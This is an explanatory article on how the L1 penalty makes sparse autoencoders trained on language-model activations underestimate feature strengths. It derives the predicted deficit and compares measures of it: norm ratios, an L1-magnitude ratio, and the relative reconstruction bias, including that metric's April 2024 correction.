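# Measuring activation shrinkage in trained sparse autoencoders

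## Sparse autoencoders, the L1 penalty and the size of the predicted bias

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, to break them into parts that people can interpret. Its input is an activation vector x, the few hundred or few thousand numbers that the language model computes at one point while processing a token. Its output, the reconstruction x̂, approximates x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection, each scaled by some amount. An L1 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to the sum of these amounts, keeps the number of directions small but also makes the amounts too small. This error, called shrinkage or feature suppression, affects anyone who uses the amounts to measure how strongly a concept is present or who feeds x̂ back into the model in place of x.

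People want such a decomposition because single neurons are poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer transformer. The directions they found include ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64 strings.

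Newer designs limit or remove the penalty's effect on activation magnitudes. A later training recipe on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses one of these designs, JumpReLU. L1 SAEs are still available, though. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the manual for a widely used training library, lists them as the "standard" type, alongside Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs.

### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

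An SAE has one hidden layer, whose units go by the name of latents. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write its two halves as

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset b_dec from the input, applies a linear map, adds a bias, and replaces every negative result with zero (the ReLU). This gives one non-negative number f_i(x) per latent, called the latent activation. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's decoder direction d_i, a column of W_dec, by that latent's activation, sums the results, and adds b_dec back. The set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and the number of directions is the dictionary width. On a typical input, nearly all latent activations are zero. The latents with nonzero activations form the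 active set.

Training adjusts all these weights to minimise, on average over many inputs,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latent activations, since these are never negative. Researchers would like to penalise the number of active latents, but that count changes in whole steps and has no useful gradient, so they penalise the sum instead. Shrinkage occurs because the sum, unlike the count, is larger when a latent's activation is 10 than when it is 0.1.

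Halving every latent activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the L1 penalty. Repeating this would drive the penalty close to zero without making the activations any sparser. The usual fix is to hold every decoder direction at length one. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013), a paper on autoencoders for images, describes the same ambiguity and the same remedy. With unit-length directions, the activation f_i(x) is also the length of latent i's contribution to the reconstruction, in the units of x, so it makes sense to ask whether that length is right.

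Three numbers describe how a trained SAE performs. L0 is the average number of active latents per input. Mean squared error is the average of ‖x − x̂‖², often divided by the size of the inputs to make it a fraction. Loss recovered measures damage to the language model. Researchers run the model with x̂ spliced in at the place of x, record its cross-entropy loss (its average error in predicting the next token), and compute

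loss recovered = 1 − (CE_SAE − CE_clean) / (CE_zero − CE_clean)

where CE_clean is the loss of the untouched model and CE_zero the loss when a vector of zeros replaces x. A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0.

The percentage of loss recovered depends on how much the loss rises when the activations are replaced with zeros, so it works for comparing SAEs at one site but can mislead across sites. For one L1-trained SAE on the residual stream of Gemma-7B at layer 20 (the residual stream is the running total that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to), Rajamanoharan and colleagues report a clean loss of 2.54, a zero-replacement loss of 19.59 and a spliced loss of 3.62. This SAE scores 93.7% even though it raises the model's loss by 1.08. At the output of the MLP block in layer 13, zeros raise the loss only from 2.543 to 2.588, so an SAE that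 adds just 0.022 to the loss scores 51%. Bricken and colleagues similarly warn that removing a whole layer may be an especially bad baseline, which would inflate the percentage.

Raising λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, raising λ from 2 to 10 on the MLP layer of a one-layer model cut L0 from 99.6 to 20.1. Normalised squared error rose from 3.1% to 13.1%, and loss recovered fell from 98.3% to 91.4%. Some of the extra error comes from latents that dropped out, and some from latents that stayed active but had activations that were too low. These totals don't show how much comes from each.

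### The deficit for a single latent

Suppose one latent is active, its decoder direction d is exactly right, and the input is x = g·d, where g is the true strength. (The offset b_dec plays no part and can be ignored.) An activation of f = g would reconstruct x perfectly. Now cut the activation by a small amount δ. The squared error rises from zero to δ², and the penalty falls by λδ. For small δ the saving is always larger than the cost, since δ² is tiny compared with λδ, so the perfect reconstruction is never the cheapest one. The net saving λδ − δ² is greatest at δ = λ/2, which gives

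f = g − λ/2 if g is larger than λ/2, and f = 0 otherwise.

In the example that Rajamanoharan and colleagues draw, λ = 1 and the true strength is 1, but the latent's activation is ½. This shrinkage does not increase sparsity, because the latent counts as active either way.

The deficit λ/2 does not depend on g. Strong and weak latents lose the same absolute amount, so weak ones lose a far larger share, and a latent whose true strength is below λ/2 never fires. The deficit also does not depend on how often the latent fires. If the feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, the average loss is p times the expression above, because the remaining inputs contribute nothing. Multiplying by p does not change where the minimum is.

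The predicted deficit, λ/2, depends on the training settings. Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey, who wrote earlier in 2024, with raising awareness of shrinkage in SAEs. Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70m, a small open language model whose activation vectors have d = 512 entries. Their loss was ‖x − x̂‖²/d + c‖f‖₁ with c = 0.002. Multiplying this loss by d does not move its minimum and gives the form used here, with λ = cd = 1.024, so the predicted deficit is 0.512.

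| True strength g | Predicted activation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 2 | 1.49 | 26% |
| 5 | 4.49 | 10% |
| 20 | 19.49 | 3% |

Wright and Sharkey tested both predictions on their trained SAEs and found less support for the one about frequency than for the one about strength.

The result is older than SAEs. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. Finding the best latent activations for one input with a fixed decoder is the same problem, except that the coefficients can't be negative.

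Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove the formula for any number of latents whose decoder directions are orthogonal, so that each latent can be treated separately. They also show that if a component of the activation has root-mean-square length b and is scattered at random over m orthogonal directions, the expected squared length that survives the threshold is at most b²·√(2/π)·exp(−u²/2)/u, where u = λ√m/(2b). With Wright and Sharkey's λ, a component of length 2 that lies along one direction produces a latent activation of 1.49 and keeps 55% of its squared length. If it is scattered over 100 directions, each piece has a typical size of 0.2, well under the threshold of 0.512, and at most 1.2% of the squared length is expected to survive. Ma and colleagues offer this as a stylised model with a perfect dictionary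 and exactly optimal activations, so the 1.2% does not predict how much a real SAE would keep. The model does show that the same mechanism shrinks the activations of strong latents and removes weak ones entirely.

### Several latents active together

A dictionary with more directions than x has entries cannot keep them all at right angles, so latents that are active on the same input usually overlap. Let S be the active set, D_S the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions in S, and **1** a column of ones. With the active set held fixed, the loss is smooth in the remaining activations, and setting its derivative to zero gives

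2D_Sᵀ(D_S f − x) + λ**1** = 0

f = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹(D_Sᵀx − (λ/2)**1**)

Ryan Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, states this solution for the lasso in general, and shows that it is the only one whenever the active directions are linearly independent. (The squared error there carries a factor of ½, so λ in that paper stands where λ/2 stands here.) Without the penalty, the formula would be ordinary least squares: the activations that reconstruct x best from these directions. The penalty subtracts

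(λ/2)(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹**1**

from the least-squares answer. Since the directions have length one, the entries of D_SᵀD_S are just the cosines between pairs of active directions. With orthogonal directions it is the identity matrix, and each latent loses λ/2 as before.

Take two latents whose directions have cosine ρ. Adding up either row of the matrix gives 1 + ρ, so each latent loses

(λ/2) / (1 + ρ)

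At Wright and Sharkey's settings, each activation's deficit is 0.512 when the two directions are orthogonal, 0.341 when ρ = 0.5, and 1.024 when ρ = −0.5. Cutting both activations by δ shifts the reconstruction by δ(d₁ + d₂). This shift is longer when the directions are more closely aligned, so the same reduction in penalty adds more squared error, and the optimal cut is smaller. As ρ approaches 1, each latent's deficit approaches λ/4, for a total of λ/2, the same as for a single latent.

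The effect grows with the number of active latents. If k active latents all have the same pairwise cosine ρ, each activation shrinks by (λ/2)/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). With 50 active latents (Wright and Sharkey's SAEs had 13 to 80), a cosine of only 0.05 reduces the predicted deficit from 0.512 to about 0.15. The one-latent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the deficit when many latents are active, even if their pairwise cosines are small.

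Uneven overlaps can reverse the sign of the bias for an individual latent. Suppose latent A has cosine 0.6 with both B and C, while B and C are orthogonal. If λ/2 = 0.512 and all three latents are strong enough to stay active, solving the three equations gives activations that are 0.73 too low for B and C and 0.37 too high for A. One unit of A can replace some of B and some of C at once, so shifting activation from B and C to A lowers the sum. The total over the active set always falls, because the matrix of cosines is positive definite. Shrinkage is therefore a systematic underestimate of the active set as a whole, but not necessarily of each latent in it.

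The formula above takes the set of active latents as given, but the L1 penalty also influences which latents are active. Recovery guarantees for the lasso require that inactive directions not correlate too closely with the active ones. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the crowded dictionaries used for language models necessarily break this condition.

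### Why the deficit has to be measured

It is tempting to read λ off a paper, halve it, and add the result back to every active latent. The reported λ will not bear this, for a start, because research groups normalise the loss in different ways. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the entries of x while summing the penalty over latents, as Wright and Sharkey do, so their coefficient needs multiplying by the number of entries n. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also divide by n, and for the L1-trained SAEs on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B they further divide the squared error by the average input norm. Anthropic's 2024 recipe sums the squared error and instead rescales the data until the average norm is √n. (It also lets the decoder directions vary in length and multiplies each latent activation by that length in the penalty, which comes to the same thing as fixing the length at one.)

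| Setup | Reported coefficient | λ in the form used here | Predicted deficit, one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and Sharkey, Pythia-70m, n = 512 | 0.002 | 1.024 | 0.512 |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Gemma-7B residual stream, n = 3,072 | 0.0001 | 0.31 × average input norm | 15% of the average input norm |
| Anthropic, if n = 512 | 5 | 5, on rescaled data | 2.5, or 11% of the average input norm |

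Coefficients of 0.0001 and 5, which look fifty thousand times apart, lead to deficits of similar relative size.

The scale of the inputs matters even when comparing layers within one paper. If activations at one layer are ten times longer than at another, the true strengths are also ten times larger, but the predicted bias stays at λ/2, so the fraction lost is a tenth as large. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this inconsistency across layers a flaw in the original SAE design. Dividing the squared error by the average norm removes this dependence, as does rescaling the data. Neither makes λ fully comparable across models. At λ = 5, the rescaled SAEs in Anthropic's notes had an L0 of 38.7 on the MLP layer of the one-layer model and 69.9 on an MLP layer of a four-layer model.

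The encoder is a second obstacle, because the formulas describe the activations that minimise the loss for a given input, while a running SAE only applies one linear map and a ReLU. This is enough for orthogonal latents. With encoder weights equal to the decoder direction and a bias of −λ/2, the encoder computes ReLU(d·x − λ/2), which is exactly the one-latent optimum. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* likewise describes a ReLU with a bias as a one-sided shrinkage function. When latents overlap, the optimum involves the inverse of D_SᵀD_S, which changes with the active set, so no single linear map can reproduce the optimum for all inputs.

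Bricken and colleagues found that when latents have similar decoder directions, their encoder weights point further apart, which makes one latent less likely to be falsely triggered by the other. A replication published alongside their paper found a median cosine of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder weights. Bricken and colleagues call the encoder a linear approximation to stronger sparse coding algorithms. The derivation does not determine how far the encoder's activations lie above or below the optimum. It also treats the decoder's directions as fixed and correct, although they are learned in the same penalised training.

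Also, g is unknown, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features with their strengths on each input. Part of x may correspond to no latent in the dictionary. To measure how much a trained SAE underestimates, we have to compare its activations with something observable. Wright and Sharkey started with the simplest candidate, the length of x.

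## Comparing the norm of the reconstruction with the norm of the input

For a single input x, the norm ratio is ‖x̂‖/‖x‖, the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the input. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, average this ratio over many inputs and use the result as a proxy for shrinkage. The measurement requires only the SAE and a set of activation vectors, so it can be made without knowing which latents should have been active or how strongly.

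If every activation on an input is 10% too small, the latents' total contribution to x̂ is 10% too short. The L1 penalty does not act this evenly, and when latents overlap it can even push some activations up. The reconstruction still gets shorter. Let x̂_LS be the best reconstruction that the active set could give without a penalty. Leaving out the offset b_dec and substituting the earlier formula for the penalised activations gives

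‖x̂‖² = ‖x̂_LS‖² − λ‖f‖₁ − (λ²/4)·**1**ᵀ(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹**1**

Both subtracted terms are positive, so x̂ is shorter than x̂_LS whatever the overlaps.

Shrinkage reduces the norm by a larger fraction when the input has a smaller norm or is spread over more latents. For k orthogonal latents of equal true strength, the ratio of the reconstruction's norm to the input's is 1 − (λ/2)√k/‖x‖. With the deficit of λ/2 = 0.512 predicted for Wright and Sharkey's settings, an input of norm 20 has a ratio of 0.95 if it is made up of four latents and 0.87 if it is made up of 25 weaker ones.

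The decoder's offset, b_dec, makes the norm ratio less sensitive to shrinkage, because the penalty does not act on the offset. Suppose b_dec has length 10 and the latents should add a perpendicular contribution of length 5 but add only 4. The latents' contribution is 20% too short, yet the norm ratio is √116/√125 = 0.96. Subtracting b_dec from both the reconstruction and the input before taking the norms would fix this. Wright and Sharkey's decoder has an offset, and they take the norms without subtracting it.

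### Two ways to average

Suppose an SAE reconstructs an input of norm 1 at norm 0.8 and an input of norm 100 at norm 100. The mean ratio of reconstruction norm to input norm is (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.90, while the ratio of the mean norms is 100.8/101 = 0.998. The second figure is an average of the same per-input ratios weighted by input norm, so the input of norm 100 counts a hundred times as much as the input of norm 1.

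Wright and Sharkey report the mean of per-input ratios. Other descriptions are less clear. For example, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists three "shrinkage metrics": the average input norm, the average reconstruction norm, and the "ratio of output to input L2 norms". The third could be either the mean of per-input ratios or the ratio of the two averages. When a paper reports all three numbers, readers can divide the average reconstruction norm by the average input norm and see whether the result matches the reported ratio.

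The choice matters most in models with "massive activations", unusually large values that appear in a few dimensions and at a few token positions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) find that 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction in the middle layers of the ten models they tested. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, which have no L1 penalty, explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If the reconstructions are scaled to minimize squared error, and norms are measured from the mean activation, the root-mean-square norm of the reconstructions is 0.9998 of the inputs' norm. Outside the dominant direction, the same calculation gives 0.82. A pooled ratio for such a model therefore barely reflects the part of the activation that most latents represent.

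Leaving out the first token of each text sometimes helps. In Llama-3.1-8B it cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. The mean of per-input ratios is safer here, since a rare input with a very large norm gets the same weight as any other. But inputs with small norms can inflate this mean, since an input of norm 0.1 reconstructed at norm 1 contributes a ratio of 10. The two conventions give the same result when every input has the same norm, such as when researchers rescale each activation vector to a fixed length before training.

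### The ratios in Pythia-70m

In February 2024, Wright and Sharkey published norm ratios for SAEs on the residual stream after each of Pythia-70m's six layers. Each SAE had 2,048 latents and was trained with a coefficient of 0.002 for six passes over 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

| Layer | Mean norm ratio | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 16.8 |
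| 3 | 0.845 | 45.5 |
| 4 | 0.861 | 38.5 |
| 5 | 0.868 | 49.8 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 80.7 |

In the first five layers, the average reconstruction is 11% to 16% shorter than its input. Wright and Sharkey take this as evidence that shrinkage was a significant problem in SAEs of the time. In the last layer, the average reconstruction is almost as long as its input, although that layer's SAE used the same coefficient.

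### An imperfect reconstruction should be shorter than its input

A ratio of 0.87 does not necessarily mean 13% shrinkage, because a reconstruction can also have a smaller norm than the input when the dictionary lacks a direction. For example, if x = (1, 1) and the dictionary's only direction is (1, 0), the best reconstruction is (1, 0). Its norm is 1 and the input's is √2, so the ratio is 0.71. This gap exists because the dictionary cannot represent the second coordinate, even though the latent's activation is exactly right and no penalty is involved.

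Scaling up the reconstruction until the norm ratio reaches 1 would give (1.41, 0) and raise the squared error from 1 to 1.17. So a norm ratio of 1 is the wrong target for an SAE with any reconstruction error.

In general, if θ is the angle between x̂ and x, the length that minimises the error is ‖x‖cos θ. The norm ratio is therefore a product of two factors:

‖x̂‖/‖x‖ = cos θ × (actual length of x̂ / best length of x̂)

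Only the second factor concerns scale. In the example, a penalty of λ = 0.4 would lower the activation from 1 to 0.8, making the norm ratio 0.71 × 0.8 = 0.57. One could not tell from the ratio alone how much of its shortfall from 1 was due to the penalty.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues make the same point about averages. If an SAE is unbiased but imperfect, its reconstructions must have a lower mean squared norm than its inputs, and shrinkage lowers that norm further. They instead use the relative reconstruction bias, which removes the effect of the angle between the reconstruction and the input.

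The angle effect is large enough to matter for Pythia-70m. When x̂ has the best length, the squared error and the squared norm of x̂ add up to ‖x‖², so the norm ratio is √(1 − e), where e is the squared error as a fraction of ‖x‖². A ratio of 0.887 corresponds to e = 21%, and 0.845 to e = 29%. Errors of that size would explain the ratios in layers 1 to 5 without any shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey list the mean squared error for each layer but not the norms of the inputs, so e cannot be calculated from their table. Some of the shortfall does come from scale, because refitting the scale without the penalty raised the ratios. But the ratios in layers 1 to 5 stayed below 1, and Wright and Sharkey suggest missing features as one cause.

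By the same reasoning, layer 6's ratio of 0.995 looks less reassuring. A well-scaled reconstruction has that ratio only if its squared error is about 1% of the input's squared norm. Layer 6 has the highest mean squared error of the six layers, 0.117 against 0.016 to 0.065 for the others. Either its inputs are long enough that this error is still only about 1% of their squared norm, or many of its reconstructions are longer than the length that would minimize the error given their direction. The ratio alone cannot distinguish these cases.

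### Inflation on the longest inputs

Reconstructions can also be far too long. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) compared a standard SAE with a new design that scores latents mainly by the angle between the input and the latent's encoder weights. Both had 65,536 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. Naihin and Stambler sorted the tokens into four equal groups by activation norm. In the group with the largest norms, the standard SAE's reconstructions had 9.5 times the norm of the inputs.

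The "standard" SAE here is a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. It pools the latent scores for a whole batch of tokens and keeps only the largest, 80 per token on average. Since a latent's score is an inner product with the input, doubling the input's norm roughly doubles the score. Inputs with large norms therefore get more active latents as well as larger activations. Naihin and Stambler found 55,789 latents in the standard SAE with no counterpart in the new one, and 86% of these latents' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the largest input norms. They did not test an L1-trained SAE, so the result is not evidence that L1-trained SAEs inflate such inputs to a similar degree. It does show that a norm ratio can be too high as well as too low.

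Averages over all inputs can hide such a failure. The standard SAE explained 74% to 78% of the variance in each of the other three groups. With lengths measured from the mean activation, a well-scaled reconstruction of that quality has a norm ratio of 0.86 to 0.88. If three groups had a ratio of 0.87 and the fourth had 9.5, the average would be 3.0, which would raise suspicion. But if the fourth had a ratio of 1.39, the average would be 1.0, and the SAE would look perfectly calibrated.

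Variance explained over all tokens also hid the problem. It was 0.77, compared with −184 in the longest group, where a negative value means the SAE does worse than always outputting the group's mean. Naihin and Stambler attribute the contrast to the longest group having little variance compared with all tokens. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the ratio of 9.5. A reconstruction 9.5 times as long as its input misses it by at least 8.5 input lengths, so the squared error is at least 72 times the input's squared norm. If this held across the longest quarter of the tokens, which must carry at least a quarter of the total squared norm, variance explained over all tokens could be no higher than −17. The 0.77 presumably comes from different tokens or a different kind of average. The paper also gives two values for the new design's ratio on the longest group, 0.55 and about 1.0. The 9.5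 is good evidence that severe inflation occurs, particularly since an independently trained SAE scored −136 on the same test, but it is an unreliable estimate of its typical size.

Reporting the ratio separately for short and long inputs, as Naihin and Stambler do, would be useful for L1-trained SAEs as well. By the formula 1 − (λ/2)√k/‖x‖, the ratio should rise towards 1 as ‖x‖ grows, but not exceed 1.

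### A ratio of L1 magnitudes

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses a variant called the feature shrinkage ratio:

E‖x̂‖₁ / E‖x‖₁

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the activation vector's entries. The statistic compares the reconstruction with the input, as the norm ratio does, and follows the ratio-of-means convention. It does not require known true activations and, despite its name, does not involve latent activations.

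Replacing the L2 norm with the L1 norm makes the result depend on the coordinate axes. For x = (1, 1) and x̂ = (1, 0), the L1 ratio is 0.5 and the L2 ratio is 0.71. Rotating both vectors clockwise by 45 degrees gives x = (1.41, 0) and x̂ = (0.71, −0.71). The rotation preserves both lengths and the angle between the vectors, so the L2 ratio is still 0.71, but the L1 ratio is now 1. The two ratios agree when x̂ is a scaled-down copy of x.

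The paper also defines a measure on the latents, which is the sum of the latent activations divided by the number of active latents, averaged over inputs. Computing it doesn't require the true activations either, but there is no reference value to compare it with, so an average activation of 3 could be too low or exactly right.

The reported values of the feature shrinkage ratio come from three kinds of SAE. The first uses the ordinary L1 penalty. The second, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each input and has no penalty. The third, the paper's own AEN-SAE, weakens the L1 penalty on latents that are often active and adds a small squared penalty.

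| Data | SAE | L0 | L1-magnitude ratio | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, overlapping directions | TopK | about 16 | 0.996 | 47% |
| Synthetic, overlapping directions | AEN-SAE | about 16 | 0.996 | 51% |
| Synthetic, overlapping directions | TopK | about 32 | 0.996 | 55% |
| Synthetic, overlapping directions | AEN-SAE | about 32 | 0.997 | 67% |
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | L1 penalty | about 22 | about 0.75 | not reported |
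| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | TopK | 128 | 0.954 | 90% |
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | AEN-SAE | 127.5 | 0.876 | 85% |

The synthetic rows show that an SAE can have an L2 ratio near 1 without reconstructing what distinguishes one input from another. Each synthetic input is a sum of 16 directions with strengths between 1 and 3, and any two directions have a cosine of about 0.9, so all the inputs point nearly the same way. This set-up implies that the mean input accounts for about 98.8% of the average squared norm. An SAE that always output the mean, which it can do with the offset b_dec alone, would have an L2 ratio of about 0.994, barely below the trained SAEs' 0.996.

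The variance explained helps interpret the Pythia-70m rows. A well-scaled reconstruction that explains 90% of the variance has an L2 ratio of about 0.95, which is the TopK SAE's ratio. Given its variance explained, the AEN-SAE should have a ratio of about 0.92, but its ratio is 0.876. It therefore seems to underestimate by about another 5%, even though its design is meant to eliminate shrinkage. This check is rough because it compares an L1 ratio with an L2 prediction.

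The paper puts the loss of magnitude at about 25% for the SAE with the ordinary L1 penalty. TopK SAEs in the same experiment explained 68% of the variance at an L0 of 16 and 76% at an L0 of 32. Well-scaled reconstructions that explain this much variance can have norms 13% to 18% smaller than the input's, so half or more of the 25% could come from using so few latents.

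## The relative reconstruction bias

The relative reconstruction bias γ, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues use in place of the norm ratio, is the one number by which to divide every reconstruction to get the lowest mean squared error:

γ = the value of γ′ that minimises E‖x̂/γ′ − x‖²

Here E is the average over a large set of inputs. If γ is 0.8, the reconstructions fit best when multiplied by 1/0.8 = 1.25. Rajamanoharan and colleagues divided by γ′ so that values below 1 would indicate shrinkage. The statistic is now fairly standard. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, computes it along with L0 and loss recovered, and *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* lists it next to the norm ratio.

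### Deriving the formula

Let A = E‖x̂‖² be the mean squared norm of the reconstructions, N = E‖x‖² the mean squared norm of the inputs, and B = E[x̂·x] the average inner product of a reconstruction with its input. Writing s for 1/γ′ and expanding the square gives

E‖s·x̂ − x‖² = s²A − 2sB + N

This is a parabola in s. Its slope, 2sA − 2B, is zero at s = B/A, so

γ = A/B = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂·x]

B must be positive, as it is for any SAE worth measuring. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025), a paper on SAEs for medical text, reaches the same result by differentiating with respect to γ′ directly.

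Training code usually doesn't log B. It does log the mean squared error, M = E‖x̂ − x‖², and expanding that square gives M = A + N − 2B. Solving for B and substituting,

γ = 2A / (A + N − M)

Suppose the mean squared norm is 100 for the inputs and 64 for the reconstructions, and the mean squared error is 20. Then γ = 128/144 ≈ 0.89. The reconstructions are about 11% too short, although their root-mean-square norm is 20% below that of the inputs.

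All three quantities have to be in the same units. If the code averages the squared error over the n entries of x, M needs to be multiplied by n. A and N are averages of squared norms, which differ from squares of average norms. For example, two inputs with norms 1 and 7 have a mean squared norm of 25, but the square of their average norm is 16. γ therefore can't be calculated from the average input and output norms in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* alone.

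### What training does to γ

Let r = x − x̂ be the residual, the part of the input that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Since B − A = E[x̂·r],

1/γ = 1 + E[x̂·r] / E‖x̂‖²

So γ is 1 exactly when the residual has zero average inner product with the reconstruction. A positive average means that part of the residual lies along the reconstruction, and lengthening every reconstruction by the same factor would recover some of it. If the average is zero, the residual may still be large, but rescaling all the reconstructions together would not reduce it.

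Training on an L1 penalty makes this average positive by a predictable amount. Multiply all the encoder's weights and biases by 1 + ε, for a tiny ε. Every latent activation grows by the same factor, and the active set on each input stays the same. At a minimum of the training loss, the resulting changes in the squared error and in the penalty must cancel to first order, which requires

E[(W_dec f)·r] = (λ/2)·E‖f‖₁

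The decoder's offset b_dec carries no penalty, so at the same minimum the residual averages to zero and the offset adds nothing to E[x̂·r]. Together these give

1/γ = 1 + λ·E‖f‖₁ / (2·E‖x̂‖²)

For a single latent with no offset, this reduces to the earlier result f = g − λ/2. But it doesn't require the latents to be orthogonal or the encoder to find the best activations for each input. It holds for any L1 SAE that has reached a minimum, and γ for such an SAE is always below 1 when measured on its training data. If an L1-trained SAE has γ above 1, the penalty is not the cause, and the more likely explanation is incomplete training or a mismatch between the training and evaluation data.

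The same argument gives γ = 1 at the minimum for designs whose penalty doesn't depend on activation size. Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues propose, use one part of the encoder to decide which latents are active and another to set their activations, and apply the L1 penalty only to the first. Scaling up the second part therefore leaves the penalty unchanged. JumpReLU SAEs set a threshold for each latent. O'Neill and colleagues trained theirs with a penalty only on the number of active latents, so scaling up the encoder and the thresholds together doesn't change the penalty either. Both papers find values close to 1 for these designs. This confirms that the designs remove the bias in overall scale, but it is weak evidence that the individual activations are right, since a poor dictionary trained the same way would also end up near 1.

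### Norm ratio divided by cosine

Two familiar quantities combine to give γ. One is the root-mean-square norm ratio,

R = √(E‖x̂‖² / E‖x‖²)

and the other is the aggregate cosine, which measures how well the reconstructions line up with their inputs overall:

C = E[x̂·x] / √(E‖x̂‖² · E‖x‖²)

Dividing R by C cancels the input norm and leaves A/B, so

γ = R/C

R weights inputs by their squared norm, unlike Wright and Sharkey's mean of per-input ratios. The mean squared error divided by the mean squared input norm is 1 + R² − 2RC.

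| R | C | γ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1% |

In the second row, γ is 1, so the reconstructions already have the best possible scale, although the norm ratio of 0.9 could be read as 10% shrinkage. The last row has the same norm ratio, but there the whole shortfall is due to shrinkage. In the third row, the reconstructions have the same norm as the inputs, which makes them 11% too long.

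### The correction of April 2024

The first version of the Gated SAE paper had a different formula for γ:

√( E‖x̂‖² / (E‖x‖² − E‖x̂ − x‖²) )

Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum on 25 April 2024. In the comments, Sam Marks tried the formula on a one-dimensional input x = 1 with reconstruction x̂ = ½. The formula should give ½ but gives 1/√3, or about 0.58.

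Senthooran Rajamanoharan traced the mistake to a confusion between two errors. The square-root formula is correct with the error that remains after the best rescaling, but the paper used the error before rescaling. In the example with squared norms of 100 and 64, the error is 20 before rescaling and 19 after. Using 19 gives the correct answer, √(64/81) = 0.889, while using 20 gives √(64/80) = 0.894.

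Those two values are close because the first version's formula is nearly correct when shrinkage is mild. Substituting M = A + N − 2B turns that formula into √(γ/(2 − γ)), where γ is the correct value. It gives 0.905 when γ is 0.9 and 0.816 when γ is 0.8. The formula is exact at γ = 1 and too high otherwise, so it made shrinkage look slightly milder than it was. Because the error is small, the revised figure, which compares Gated and L1-trained SAEs on a one-layer model, supports the same conclusion as the original.

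The first version also defined γ incorrectly, as the value of γ′ that minimises E‖x̂ − γ′x‖², which scales the input towards the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan had meant to scale the reconstruction towards the input but made a mistake when rearranging the expression. The team corrected both equations and thanked Marks in the revised paper.

### Scaling x̂ towards x, or x towards x̂

Marks pointed out that the two definitions disagree whenever x and x̂ point in different directions. In that case, if multiplying x̂ by 1.25 gives the best match to x, multiplying x by 0.8 does not give the best match to x̂. The best multiplier for the input is B/N, which equals RC, while γ is R/C, so the two are equal only if C = 1. With R = C = 0.9, γ is 1 and the other measure is 0.81.

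Marks's example is two almost perpendicular vectors. Scaling either one can't bring it close to the other, so the best scaling factor for each is nearly zero, and two numbers near zero can't be reciprocals. The same asymmetry appears in regression, where the line that best predicts y from x is not the line that best predicts x from y unless the correlation is perfect.

This led Marks to wonder more broadly whether the usual measures of shrinkage capture anything real. If two vectors have the same length and there is any angle between them, shrinking either one brings it closer to the other. Marks was also puzzled that the paper's figure showed no shrinkage for Gated SAEs, which reconstruct imperfectly and so ought to show some under the printed definition.

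Rohin Shah, another of the paper's authors, replied that the need to shrink imperfect reconstructions was the main reason for inventing the metric. This shrinkage affects the ratio of squared norms, and Shah expected that ratio to be below 1 even for Gated SAEs. The γ that minimises reconstruction error was meant to capture only the bias from the L1 penalty, not the effect of the angle between the input and its reconstruction.

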